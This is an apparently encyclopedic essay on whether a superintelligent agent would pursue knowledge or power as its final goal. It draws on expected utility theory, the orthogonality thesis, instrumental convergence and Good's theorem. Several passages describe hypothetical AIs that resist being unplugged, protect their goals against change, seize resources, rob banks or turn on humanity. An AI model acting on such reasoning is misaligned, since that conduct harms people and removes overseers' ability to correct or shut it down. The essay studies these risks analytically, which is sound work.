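# Knowledge or Power as the Ultimate Aim of a Superintelligent Agent

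## What it means for an agent to want knowledge or power

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have not settled what such an agent would want above all else, but two natural answers are knowledge and power. People value both, and both appear on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, one of the longest such lists, which is reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. But an artificial agent need not share human tastes. It might want knowledge or power for its own sake, or it might want something else and seek them only because they help it get that.

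### How an agent chooses

The standard account of rational choice is expected utility theory. It needs a list of possible outcomes, a number for each outcome (its utility) that measures how strongly the agent prefers it, and the probability of each outcome given each act. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o), summed over every outcome o,

and the agent picks the act with the highest total.

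The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 for her, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 for certain, while leaving it gives an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would be better, by 4.4 to 4. So to predict what an agent will do, we need to know not only that it prefers more knowledge to less, but how strongly it prefers knowledge, and over what.

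Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. A utility function can count truths learned, tonnes of matter owned, or paperclips.

A real system may contain no utility function. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, distinguishes a utility function that programmers write into a machine from one that an observer uses to summarise what the machine already prefers. For systems without a written goal, he offers the rough test that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals.

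Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no physically possible computer could work out which plan best serves a single overriding goal, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. He says organisms cope by having many partly conflicting values that filter out most options in advance. He thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, absorb such filters from human text and take their goals from users. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask for these models' ultimate aim, since they have none of their own. His argument against single-goal agents seems weaker, because it applies only to a machine that scores every possible plan. An agent could instead pursue one final goal using many learned shortcuts, though those shortcuts might become goals themselves.

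### Ends, means and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of helping people in need, which is good because it satisfies their needs, which is good because it pleases them, and eventually the answer is that this is simply good. In the umbrella example, the utilities of the outcomes represent the walker's final goals. Her preference for taking the umbrella is instrumental, so she no longer has it if the sky clears.

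Philosophers often say "intrinsic" for what an agent values as an end, but *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes a proposal to distinguish intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which is value for the thing's own sake. Only final value matters here, and only as a fact about the agent. A machine could treat knowledge as an end whether or not knowledge deserves to be one.

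In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On this view, great intelligence would not push an agent towards particular ends, such as satisfying curiosity. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which an agent can use to pursue any end. His deliberately odd examples are an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, one that calculates the decimals of pi for ever, and one that maximises paperclips.

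Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly worth wanting and then want it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, discovering what is worth wanting would not by itself make an agent want it. If he was wrong, an agent could still have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend. And if full rationality requires a grasp of moral facts, an agent could lack full rationality and still plan superbly.

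Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe can hardly function. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Wanting knowledge comes close to breaking the second condition, since a goal about what one knows is a goal about one's own mind. But unlike the wish to be stupid, it gives an agent no reason to damage its own intelligence. Wanting power does not raise this problem. Both aims therefore remain possible final goals for a superintelligence, though the thesis gives no reason to think either is likely.

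### What "wanting knowledge" can mean

Epistemic goals are goals about what the agent knows, learns or predicts correctly, and people tend to conflate several of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* treats the question of which values belong in "the epistemic goal" as unsettled. The differences matter a good deal for an agent that will act on the goal.

One way to want knowledge is to want to learn as much as possible. Only new knowledge advances this goal, so an agent that had read a complete and correct encyclopaedia of the universe would have nothing left to pursue.

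Being right about as much as possible is a different goal, because it concerns the state of the agent's beliefs and not how they got there. It combines two aims, since William James pointed out that "believe truth" and "shun error" are separate commandments. Treanor, in *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, discusses an analogy by the epistemologist Wayne Riggs that shows how they can conflict, using two inspectors at widget factories. Mr. Nervous lets through one working widget all year and no defective ones. Ms. Careless lets through 90,000 working widgets and 10,000 defective ones. If each defective widget cancels w good ones, Ms. Careless scores 90,000 − 10,000w against Mr. Nervous's 1, and she stays ahead until w reaches about nine. A superintelligence told to have true beliefs would need a similar number for how many true beliefs a false one cancels. The higher that number, the less it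 would believe, until it hardly committed itself to anything. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2016) gives James's commandments an exact form in terms of epistemic utility, first for outright belief and disbelief and then for degrees of belief.

Treanor's own objection is more basic. He thinks counting truths is hopeless, because there are at least as many true propositions as real numbers, so no finite amount of study reduces the number that remain unknown. Truths also differ in size. We learn more about Mark from "Mark is a bachelor" than about Jane from "Jane is female". He proposes to measure how closely the agent's picture of the world resembles the world. Suppose several robots form beliefs about the cubic mile around the summit of Chimborazo, a mountain in Ecuador. One is wrong only about the height, by a millimetre. Another has the mountain's shape right but takes the glaciers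 for mayonnaise and the air for water. Each robot holds infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones, yet the first clearly did better than the second. Resemblance seems a more sensible goal to give an agent than a tally of facts, but Treanor admits that nobody has a good theory of what it consists in.

Another kind of agent wants the answer to one given question, such as how many grains of sand are on Boracay. It may learn a great deal while finding the answer, but it has no use for that knowledge afterwards.

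### What "wanting power" can mean

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and resources are one source of it. Goals that concern power or resources, called resource goals here, differ from one another as much as epistemic goals do. For example, an agent in charge of a reservoir would respond differently to even the first request for water depending on its goal. If it wants to hold matter and energy, it keeps the reservoir full. If it wants to control what happens, it decides which fields get water and is willing to empty the reservoir to get the result it chose. If it wants to keep its options open, it avoids anything it cannot undo, so it neither drains the reservoir nor signs away the right to drain it.

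Tarsney defines an agent's options at a given position in the world as a set of "lotteries", meaning probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about by some course of action. An agent gains power in a minimal sense when its set gains new lotteries without losing any, as when it gets a key to one more room. It gains power in a stronger sense when the set grows in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever its goals are. More money, energy or computing capacity might have that effect. Tarsney concedes that the stronger sense involves some idealisation, because real choices nearly always remove some options while adding others.

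In ordinary speech, power can also mean the ability to bring about what one desires. If an agent's ultimate aim is power in this sense, its goal is the ability to reach that same goal, which is circular and doesn't identify anything in the world that the agent wants. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would want power for its own sake must therefore define power without reference to the agent's other wants, as matter held, events controlled or options available.

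Wanting knowledge and wanting power are less distinct than they look. Information counts as a source of power on Tarsney's definition, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned and so loses no options by learning it, if learning it uses no resources.

### The four cases

An agent can want either knowledge or power as an end or as a means. The cases are easiest to compare when all the agents are doing the same task, here surveying the asteroid belt.

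| | As an end | As a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | The agent surveys the belt to know what is there, and would do so if nobody ever used the map. | The agent makes paperclips and surveys the belt to find iron. It skips any asteroid that it expects to contain none. |
| **Power** | The agent wants to have asteroids at its disposal. It surveys them in order to seize them, and has no plans for them after that. | The agent calculates digits of pi and wants asteroids as raw material for processors. |

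For some months an observer might see no difference between an agent that wants something as a means and one that wants it as an end. They behave differently once the means stops being useful. The umbrella example shows how to calculate the value of knowledge that is only a means. With a perfect forecast, the walker would carry the umbrella only on wet days, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 instead of 5, so the forecast is worth 2 to her. If the forecast could not change her choice, it would be worth nothing to her, but an agent that wants knowledge as an end would still look at it.

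An agent can fall under several of these cases. Its utility function may give weight to both knowledge and power, and an agent that wants knowledge for its own sake will also want some of it as a tool. Although Bostrom's pi calculator seems to seek knowledge, it is closer to the paperclip maker if its utility depends on how many digits exist on its storage devices, because the digits are then a product like paperclips.

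### Goals with no finishing line

An unbounded goal is one that the agent can always satisfy further, so no finite achievement completes it. The sand counter can finish its task, but the pi calculator cannot, and neither can an agent that wants to learn every truth, if Treanor is right about how many there are. Wanting as much matter as possible is also unbounded, because more matter would always satisfy the goal further, even though physics may limit how much the agent can get.

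This is a claim about goals, and a goal can be unbounded even if the agent's utilities are bounded. Suppose the utility of knowing n digits of pi is n/(n + 1). It is 0.9 after nine digits and 0.99 after ninety-nine, and every further digit increases it, but it never reaches 1. Utilities that grow without limit cause trouble for expected utility theory itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among the main challenges to the theory.

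A goal that can be completed is also less of a safeguard than one would hope. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring the means to test as long as this sacrifices nothing it cares about and no other action has a higher expected utility. The sand counter could behave in the same way, because it can always become slightly more certain of its count. Such agents would stop if further testing sacrificed something they cared about, or if being certain enough fully satisfied their goal.

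### Three questions in one

Asking about a superintelligence's ultimate aim can mean asking what it would in fact want, which depends on how it came to exist. Bostrom suggests that one could predict its motives from its designers' intentions, if they are competent enough to give it a stable goal, or from the motives of the person whose brain was copied, if it began as such a copy.

He adds a further route through instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. But this route bypasses final goals, so it tells us which description best predicts the agent's conduct rather than what the agent ultimately wants. "It seeks power" might predict a pi calculator's conduct very well while misdescribing what it wants. Even as a prediction, it needs care. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the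 claim that power would help agents to realise their goals from the claim that they will pursue it, because agents have many goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. That gap is wide for an agent with mixed motives and narrower for one with a single dominant goal. Tarsney finds that without information about an agent's final goals, there is often no fact about which of its options gives it more power, so "it will take the more powerful option" predicts nothing in those cases. He argues that the prediction improves when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

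Finally, designers can ask which aim they should choose. The orthogonality thesis allows either one but gives them very little help. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. He thinks it might be possible, with deliberate effort, to build one that values scientific curiosity, but that it would probably be easier to build one that values only the decimals of pi.

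## Why each aim is useful to the other

An agent that wants only knowledge still needs matter and energy to observe and think, and an agent that wants only matter has to learn where to find it and how to get it. This is one case of a broader argument that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made in 2008 and Bostrom developed in 2012.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro often uses the example of a chess robot that values nothing but winning games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot has reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't win games while unplugged. It also has reason to break into computers and rob banks, because computing power and money for chess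 tutors would help it win.

Bostrom makes the same argument for his instrumental convergence thesis, which covers intermediate goals that would help with many different final goals in many situations. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people can have reason to do something, such as filling out a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it. The goals he discusses are preserving oneself, protecting one's final goals, improving one's cognition, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The last three matter most for the relation between knowledge and power.

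### Cognitive enhancement

Better reasoning improves an agent's decisions on any subject, so Bostrom expects many kinds of agents to want more intelligence and, for similar reasons, many kinds of information.

Omohundro (2009) stresses in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, that a system that improves its algorithms or its rate of learning will perform better for the rest of its existence. But a careless change could permanently alter its goals, so it has reason to study itself closely before it changes anything. On his account, almost any advanced agent would want self-knowledge, even if it had no curiosity about anything else.

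Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about how rational a superintelligent agent would make itself. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, and other agents can exploit it. Omohundro thinks evolution and markets remove only the flaws that some competitor is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving machine would look for every flaw that anyone might ever exploit and repair those that didn't take too many resources to fix. Bostrom replies in effect that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or refuses to bet, loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs and may save effort. He seems right that there is no general reason to remove every incoherence. But a superintelligence could probably make many repairs with little effort, and in that case the two views imply much the same behaviour.

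An agent can also have more intelligence than it needs. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice might similarly have little use for knowledge of its own. But Bostrom thinks a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if it had a fairly unbounded goal and could become the first superintelligence, and so shape the future as it liked.

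### Better technology

Technology, in its simplest form, is a more efficient way of turning inputs into outputs that the agent values. It is knowledge, but the agent can measure its worth in resources. If energy limits the pi calculator, a processor design that gets twice as many digits of pi from each joule is as good for it as twice the energy supply. Omohundro adds that an agent spends resources on such an improvement once and benefits from it for the rest of its life, so it should look for improvements early.

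Bostrom also considers a technology's drawbacks, including the effort of learning to use it and fitting it in with what the agent already has. He adds that a technology is an improvement only relative to someone's aims. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but they also made handloom weavers' skills obsolete, so the weavers who opposed them may have had good reasons.

He is more confident about a "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals that can set global policy alone. It would have reason to perfect whatever technologies help it shape the world, probably including self-replicating spacecraft. It might still leave a technology undeveloped if it foresaw no use for it, or if development would take more resources than the benefit justified. If it was unsure of its own stability, it might also avoid inventions that would make rebellion easier.

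### Resources

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without a social life could still have reason to acquire more than the computers it needs to run its mind. People accumulate a great deal of wealth to gain status, friends and influence, but an agent with mature technology could use space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work) for almost any goal. It could run itself faster and for longer, make backups or build defences.

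Once an agent can build and launch one self-replicating probe, it can also gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe without spending any more of its own resources, provided nobody else lives there. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to do this, because it could use the extra matter to protect the planet more heavily and to build computers that work out better ways to run it.

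Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion. Suppose an agent discounts the future exponentially. Because nothing travels faster than light, its resources can grow only polynomially, so the present value of later gains shrinks towards zero. But the present value of the resources spent to obtain those gains shrinks by the same factor. If launching a probe 100 million years from now would be worth the resources used at that time, the plan to launch it is worth having now.

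Bostrom's conclusion depends on the agent's circumstances. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily build spacecraft or can't turn raw matter into anything useful. An agent that starts late may find that rivals have already taken everything within reach. He also says we don't fully understand how the possible existence of other superintelligences would affect these incentives.

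### Where each author puts knowledge

Neither author lists knowledge as a single item. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) names the four drives as efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In his 2013 list, self-improvement replaces creativity, and information appears in two places.

| What the agent seeks | Omohundro's category in 2013 | Bostrom's category |
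|---|---|---|
| A more rational mind | Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement |
| Information about the world | Resource acquisition | Cognitive enhancement |
| More efficient algorithms | Efficiency | Technological perfection |
| Matter, energy and computers | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition |

Omohundro treats information about the world as a resource that an agent can get by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. Bostrom groups it with intelligence because it improves decisions. Both descriptions are accurate. A stolen map, for example, is a possession that also helps the thief choose a route. The distinction between knowledge and resources in these lists is therefore partly a matter of classification, and it does not show that an agent has separate motives for each. Tarsney counts cognitive enhancement, information and resources all as sources of power,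 although critics dispute whether agents would seek power by default.

*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) argues that knowledge comes first because agents need it to acquire any other resource. This reasonably describes an agent that plans, but it makes the dependence too one-sided. A tree collects light and water without knowing anything, and any physical agent needs energy and storage to learn.

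Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is that an agent should divide each resource so that an extra unit adds the same expected utility wherever the agent uses it. If one more joule used for telescopes would help more than one more joule used for mining, the agent should shift energy from mining to telescopes until the difference disappears. Omohundro applies the principle to sense organs, memories and the effort spent on particular mathematical theorems. It applies whether the final goal is knowledge or matter, though the two goals would lead to different allocations.

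### From knowledge to matter, and back

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine designed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The computers would be useful to the machine even if it didn't value them for their own sake. It doesn't know in advance how much computation the proof will take, so more computers give it a better chance of finding one, and of finding it sooner. If the conjecture has no proof and the machine never establishes that, it may never have a reason to stop acquiring computers.

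But hardware alone is a poor way to get a proof. If the machine checks every string of symbols from a 30-symbol alphabet, each additional symbol multiplies the work by 30. A thousand times as many computers would let it search strings only about two symbols longer. A good mathematical idea could reduce the work far more than that, so the machine has reason to want matter for more computers mainly if it can use them to look for ideas.

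The pi calculator can always use more matter, because storing twice as many digits takes twice as much storage and there is always another digit. Bostrom concludes that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would turn on us at once, even though its goal had not changed.

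An agent that only wants to hold as much matter as possible needs astronomy to find the matter and engineering to reach it. It also needs cosmology to decide where to send its probes first, because the accelerating expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Omohundro predicts that systems will explore to find resources before others do and will develop new ways to use what they have, such as fusion energy. An agent with no interest in physics for its own sake might therefore build excellent observatories. It might also investigate very odd questions, since Bostrom notes that a superintelligence could exploit physical phenomena nobody has yet discovered.

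### What information is worth

The usual measure of how much such an agent should give up to learn something is the value of information, the gain in expected utility from choosing with the information instead of without it. For the walker's weather forecast, this was 2.

Suppose a risky act yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, and a sure act yields 6. Without more information, the agent takes the sure act, because the risky one yields only 5 on average. If it could first learn how the risky act would turn out, it would get 10 half the time and take the sure 6 otherwise, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The information raises the agent's average payoff by 2, so the agent should be willing to give up any amount less than 2 to get it.

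If the sure act yields 10, the information is worth nothing, because the agent can't do better than 10 whatever it learns. It is also worth nothing if the sure act yields 0, since the risky act is then never worse. Its value peaks at 2.5, when the sure act yields 5 and the agent has no preference between the two acts.

Imperfect information can be worthless even when it is real evidence. In the earlier example with a sure payment of 6, suppose a test predicts the outcome of the risky act correctly 80% of the time. After a favourable result, the risky act is worth 8, so the agent takes it. After an unfavourable result, the agent takes the 6. Its average payoff is 7, so the test is worth 1. But if the test is right only 60% of the time, a favourable result raises the value of the risky act to exactly 6. The agent has learned something but gains nothing from it, because the sure act is still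 just as good.

### Good's theorem and its conditions

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an originally unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. In that note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), Ramsey proves that acquiring free knowledge is worthwhile in expectation.

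The proof is short. Let B be the act that looks best before the agent learns anything. Once it learns a result e, it can choose whichever act is best given e, and this is at least as good as B given e, since B is still available. If we average over all possible results, we get

Σ P(e) × [highest EU(A, given e)] ≥ Σ P(e) × EU(B, given e) = EU(B).

The left side is what the agent can expect if it looks first, and the right side is what it can expect if it doesn't. The left side is strictly greater if looking might produce a result that makes another act better than B.

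Good's result applies only when the information is free, which it almost never is, since even a fact that somebody gives away takes time to read and space to store. The agent must also revise its beliefs properly. In the standard version, it learns something for certain and adopts the probabilities it previously assigned on the supposition that it was true. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in bad light that leaves the agent 70% sure a cloth is green.

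Good's theorem also depends on the agent having exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that, under the plausible existing decision theories, the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as an agent that thinks rain is somewhere between 40% and 70% likely. This exception may not be minor, because a superintelligence asking what lies beyond known physics might have no good basis for exact probabilities.

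The proof also assumes that looking does not change the choices or their payoffs. Bostrom notes that this can fail when other agents can see what the agent knows. A guard who doesn't know the code to a vault is safer if thieves can tell that he doesn't know it. If he learned the code, ignoring it would not protect him. Bostrom gives other cases in which ignorance benefits an agent, such as when it helps the agent keep a commitment or when others prefer the agent to be ignorant. An agent might also value ignorance of certain facts for its own sake.

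The standard calculation also assumes that knowledge has no value as an end. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) treats the practical value of information separately from its epistemic value. Suppose knowing how the risky act would turn out is itself worth 1 to our agent. The information is then worth 3 when the sure act yields 6, and still worth 1 when the sure act yields 10. So Good's theorem shows why agents in general have reason to learn, but it understates how much a knowledge-seeking agent would give up to do so.

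### The asymmetry between knowledge and resources

Information has no instrumental value when it cannot change a choice, but resources seem different. Suppose the payoffs in our example are measured in digits of pi and the sure act produces 10 billion. No forecast about the risky act would help, but a second identical machine would raise the total to 20 billion. More resources keep helping as long as the agent can satisfy its goal further, while much of what there is to know about the universe makes no difference to that goal.

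Knowledge is also reusable. Once the pi calculator has found the best possible processor design, it can use that design in every machine it builds, but each machine needs its own matter. So if an agent values learning only as a tool, we should expect it to put fewer resources into learning as useful discoveries run out, and to keep acquiring matter if it can.

I would not press the contrast too far, though, because resources are useful only if the agent can do something with them. A mountain of uranium was worth little to a medieval king, who didn't know how to use it. And even when an agent can satisfy its goal further, more resources don't always help. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. The asymmetry holds only for goals that resources can advance, though these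 include most of the usual examples.

Greater resources can also make information more valuable. If an agent faces a thousand choices like the one above, and the same fact settles all of them, learning that fact is worth 2,000 instead of 2. An agent that controls a galaxy would have reason to investigate questions that were not worth a small agent's time. An agent that is gaining power could therefore seem to be growing more curious, at least until it runs out of useful questions.

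### When learning threatens the goal

Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to protect their final goals, because an agent whose goals changed would stop pursuing its original ones. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that this conflicts with improving one's model of the world, because a better model might show that the original goal was misguided or did not even make sense.

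He imagines people programming an AI to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. The AI starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that souls do not exist. It can no longer use its instructions to decide what to do, although nobody has tampered with them.

A goal about matter could run into similar trouble. Most of the mass of ordinary matter comes from the energy of the quarks and gluons inside protons and neutrons, rather than from the particles' own masses. If someone who didn't know this programmed a machine to hoard matter, the machine would have to decide whether energy counts. A goal about knowledge is no safer, because it is hard to say what counts as having more knowledge.

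Omohundro (2007) had anticipated part of the problem in a talk that he posted alongside *The Basic AI Drives*. He said that a fully rational system would foresee that its concepts might change. If it might one day replace "green" with "blue-green" and "yellow-green", its preferences should already cover that case. He admitted that we are unlikely to achieve this in practice. Bostrom suggests that an agent could translate its old goal into its new concepts. That works if the new concepts include something close enough to the old ones, as they do for "green", but it is much less clear what "soul" should become.

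Good's theorem doesn't help here, because it assumes that the possible outcomes and their utilities are fixed before the agent learns anything. An agent that foresaw the danger might avoid some lines of research to protect its goal. A matter-hoarder could do this with fairly little loss once it knew enough physics to keep hoarding. An agent that aimed to understand the world would find it much harder, because the discoveries most likely to upset its concepts are often the ones it would most want to make.

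## Whether useful means become ends in themselves

Animals that explored found more food and more ways out of danger, and their human descendants enjoy finding things out even when it gets them nothing. People also come to want money and influence beyond any use they have for them. If artificial minds develop in the same way, we can predict an agent's final goals, as well as its conduct, from the usefulness of knowledge and power. Otherwise, we can predict only what the agent will do while they remain useful to it.

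### Investigating without curiosity

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would investigate the world thoroughly but probably wouldn't be curious about it. Human curiosity combines an impulse to investigate with the pleasure of finding out and our approval of that pleasure. An effective agent needs to investigate, but the pleasure and approval are just how human brains get the investigating done.

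Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could estimate the value of information and seek out whatever seemed worth knowing, without enjoying any of it. They therefore reject as a false dilemma the argument that an AI without curiosity would add it to itself because it might otherwise die from not knowing some fact.

An agent that values knowledge only as a means can still have a reason to seek knowledge whose use nobody can foresee. A curious person may dig at an odd patch of ground just to see what is there, and find treasure. The agent can decide whether to dig based on what such patches have held before. Suppose that one odd patch in a thousand has turned out to hide something worth 500. The average patch is then worth 0.5, and the agent should dig whenever the resources needed are worth less than that, even if it has no idea what is down there. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that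 always investigates strange squawking in the bathroom, investigates discoloured ground only when this takes little effort, and revises both policies as it sees what works.

They think such an agent would outdo curious people, because human curiosity is much older than science and poorly suited to it. Students often find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor. This argument is probably right about a mature superintelligence. A younger agent is in a harder position, because to learn that only one patch in a thousand is worth digging up, it must dig up a great many or read the records of someone who did.

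### Choosing what to want

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether an AI could be persuaded to become curious. Suppose it wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes, and we offer to make it enjoy discovery. It can correctly predict that its future self would be happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that its future self would use some resources on being happy instead of on making cubes, so it turns the offer down because there would be fewer cubes.

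They compare the offer to a pill that makes people love opening car doors. People already open car doors when they want to get into a car, and the pill wouldn't make them any better at buying groceries. Similarly, chess players protect their pawns when this helps them win, and would probably play worse if they grew fond of the pawns.

This is convincing for an agent that has settled goals and doesn't already value discovery. But the same reasoning implies that an agent that valued curiosity as an end would keep it. Like the cube-maker, it would refuse an offer to replace its delight in discovery with an efficient calculation, because it would foresee less of something it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with something more efficient, but they make an exception for an AI that prefers to investigate in an emotional way. Whether curiosity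 survives therefore depends on what the agent wants by the time it can rewrite itself, which depends largely on its training.

They concede that training may mix some instrumental strategies into large language models' final values, as happened with humans, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about valuable information. They think pure calculation is the most likely outcome, but not guaranteed. They are more confident that AIs won't care about the specifically human form of curiosity. Even if they are right, an agent with a nonhuman desire for information would still want knowledge for its own sake.

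### What training produces

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern, an independent writer on AI, treats curiosity as a capability like any other, which training produces if it increases reward and not otherwise. Gwern lists several conditions for curiosity to emerge. The environment must be novel enough that habits don't suffice, but predictable enough that what the agent learns is useful. The agent must also have a memory, be able to act on what it learns (which is why plants are never curious), and live long enough for learning to be worth the effort.

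A simple choice between two levers shows why lifespan matters. The agent knows that the familiar lever pays 5 at every pull. The other lever pays 10 at every pull with probability 0.2, and otherwise never pays anything. With n pulls left, an agent that sticks to the familiar lever gets 5n. If it tries the other lever once and then uses whichever is better, it can expect

0.2 × 10n + 0.8 × 5(n − 1) = 6n − 4.

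Exploring is therefore worthwhile only when more than four pulls are left. With 100 left, exploring raises the agent's expected total from 500 to 596, but with three left, it lowers the total from 15 to 14.

Sharing experience can make exploration worthwhile for agents that would otherwise avoid it. A thousand machines with one pull each would all choose the familiar lever if each considered only its own reward. But if they take turns and pool their results and rewards, they are like one agent with a thousand pulls. One machine should try the unknown lever, and the other 999 don't need to explore. Animals can't copy their brains into their young, so every kitten has to learn to pounce for itself, whereas a fleet of robots can share everything it has learned. Gwern suggests that such a fleet might explore best if each robot committed itself completely to one hypothesis and a master model learned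 from its success or destruction. Each robot would then behave like a fanatic, even though the fleet as a whole was exploring.

A trained agent can also look curious while placing no value on information in itself. With three pulls left in the lever example, we could tell it apart from an agent that does. An agent that puts an extra value of 2 on trying something new would still try the unknown lever, because 14 + 2 is more than 15, whereas an agent that cares only about payoffs would not. Training that rewards only payoffs will tend to remove this excess curiosity, but the pressure is weak because the curious agent expects to lose only one unit out of fifteen.

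The opposing view is that curiosity may be part of how an AI becomes intelligent. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, but it learns little if the reward is too rare. Suppose an agent must make 20 correct turns in a row, each time choosing between two passages, and receives a reward only at the exit. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. An extra reward for reaching unfamiliar rooms lets it learn before it ever finds the exit. A superintelligence could plan its route without this bonus, but a system still developing into one may need it. Researchers have trained agents with such bonuses, and an agent that received them throughout its development might keep valuing novelty.

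The exploration bonus makes the agent explore more often but doesn't determine what it wants. The agent might come to want to understand the maze or simply to find new rooms, or it might want only the exit and explore out of habit. AI developers may also need the bonus less when human records and simulations can supply much of the experience the agent would otherwise get by exploring.

Humans show that a process rewarding exploration only for its usefulness can produce minds that value knowledge for its own sake. But humans meet Gwern's conditions unusually well, since each person has a long life, a good memory and a brain that nobody can copy, so they are weaker evidence about machines that can pool what they learn. A designer who wants a curious superintelligence, as Elon Musk does, can't rely on the usefulness of knowledge to make it curious.

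### Land's will to think

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that a superintelligence that started with some other goal would still end up valuing its own intelligence above everything else. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes him as saying that the drives Omohundro described are the only real purposes. Land's evidence is that every end in nature began as a means and then outgrew its use, a process he calls "hypertrophy".

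Pollack accepts Land's claim that human values may have begun as useful means. But an end's origin doesn't determine what it is now. Parental love may have evolved because it helped children survive, yet parents don't love their children as a means to spreading genes. Pollack also points out that if nature contains no higher purpose, we are free to choose any goals we like. He would choose the health and happiness of human societies, or loving his neighbour, and Land's history of values doesn't show that he should choose intelligence instead.

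Land's argument for what he calls the will to think starts from a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. Land imagines a different pill that would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing this pill means trusting something else over intelligence as a guide to what to do. He considers the refusal self-undermining, because Gandhi can't reach a reasoned decision without relying on thought. He adds that whatever we want, a superior mind would be better at getting it, and concludes that the superior mind is what we really want.

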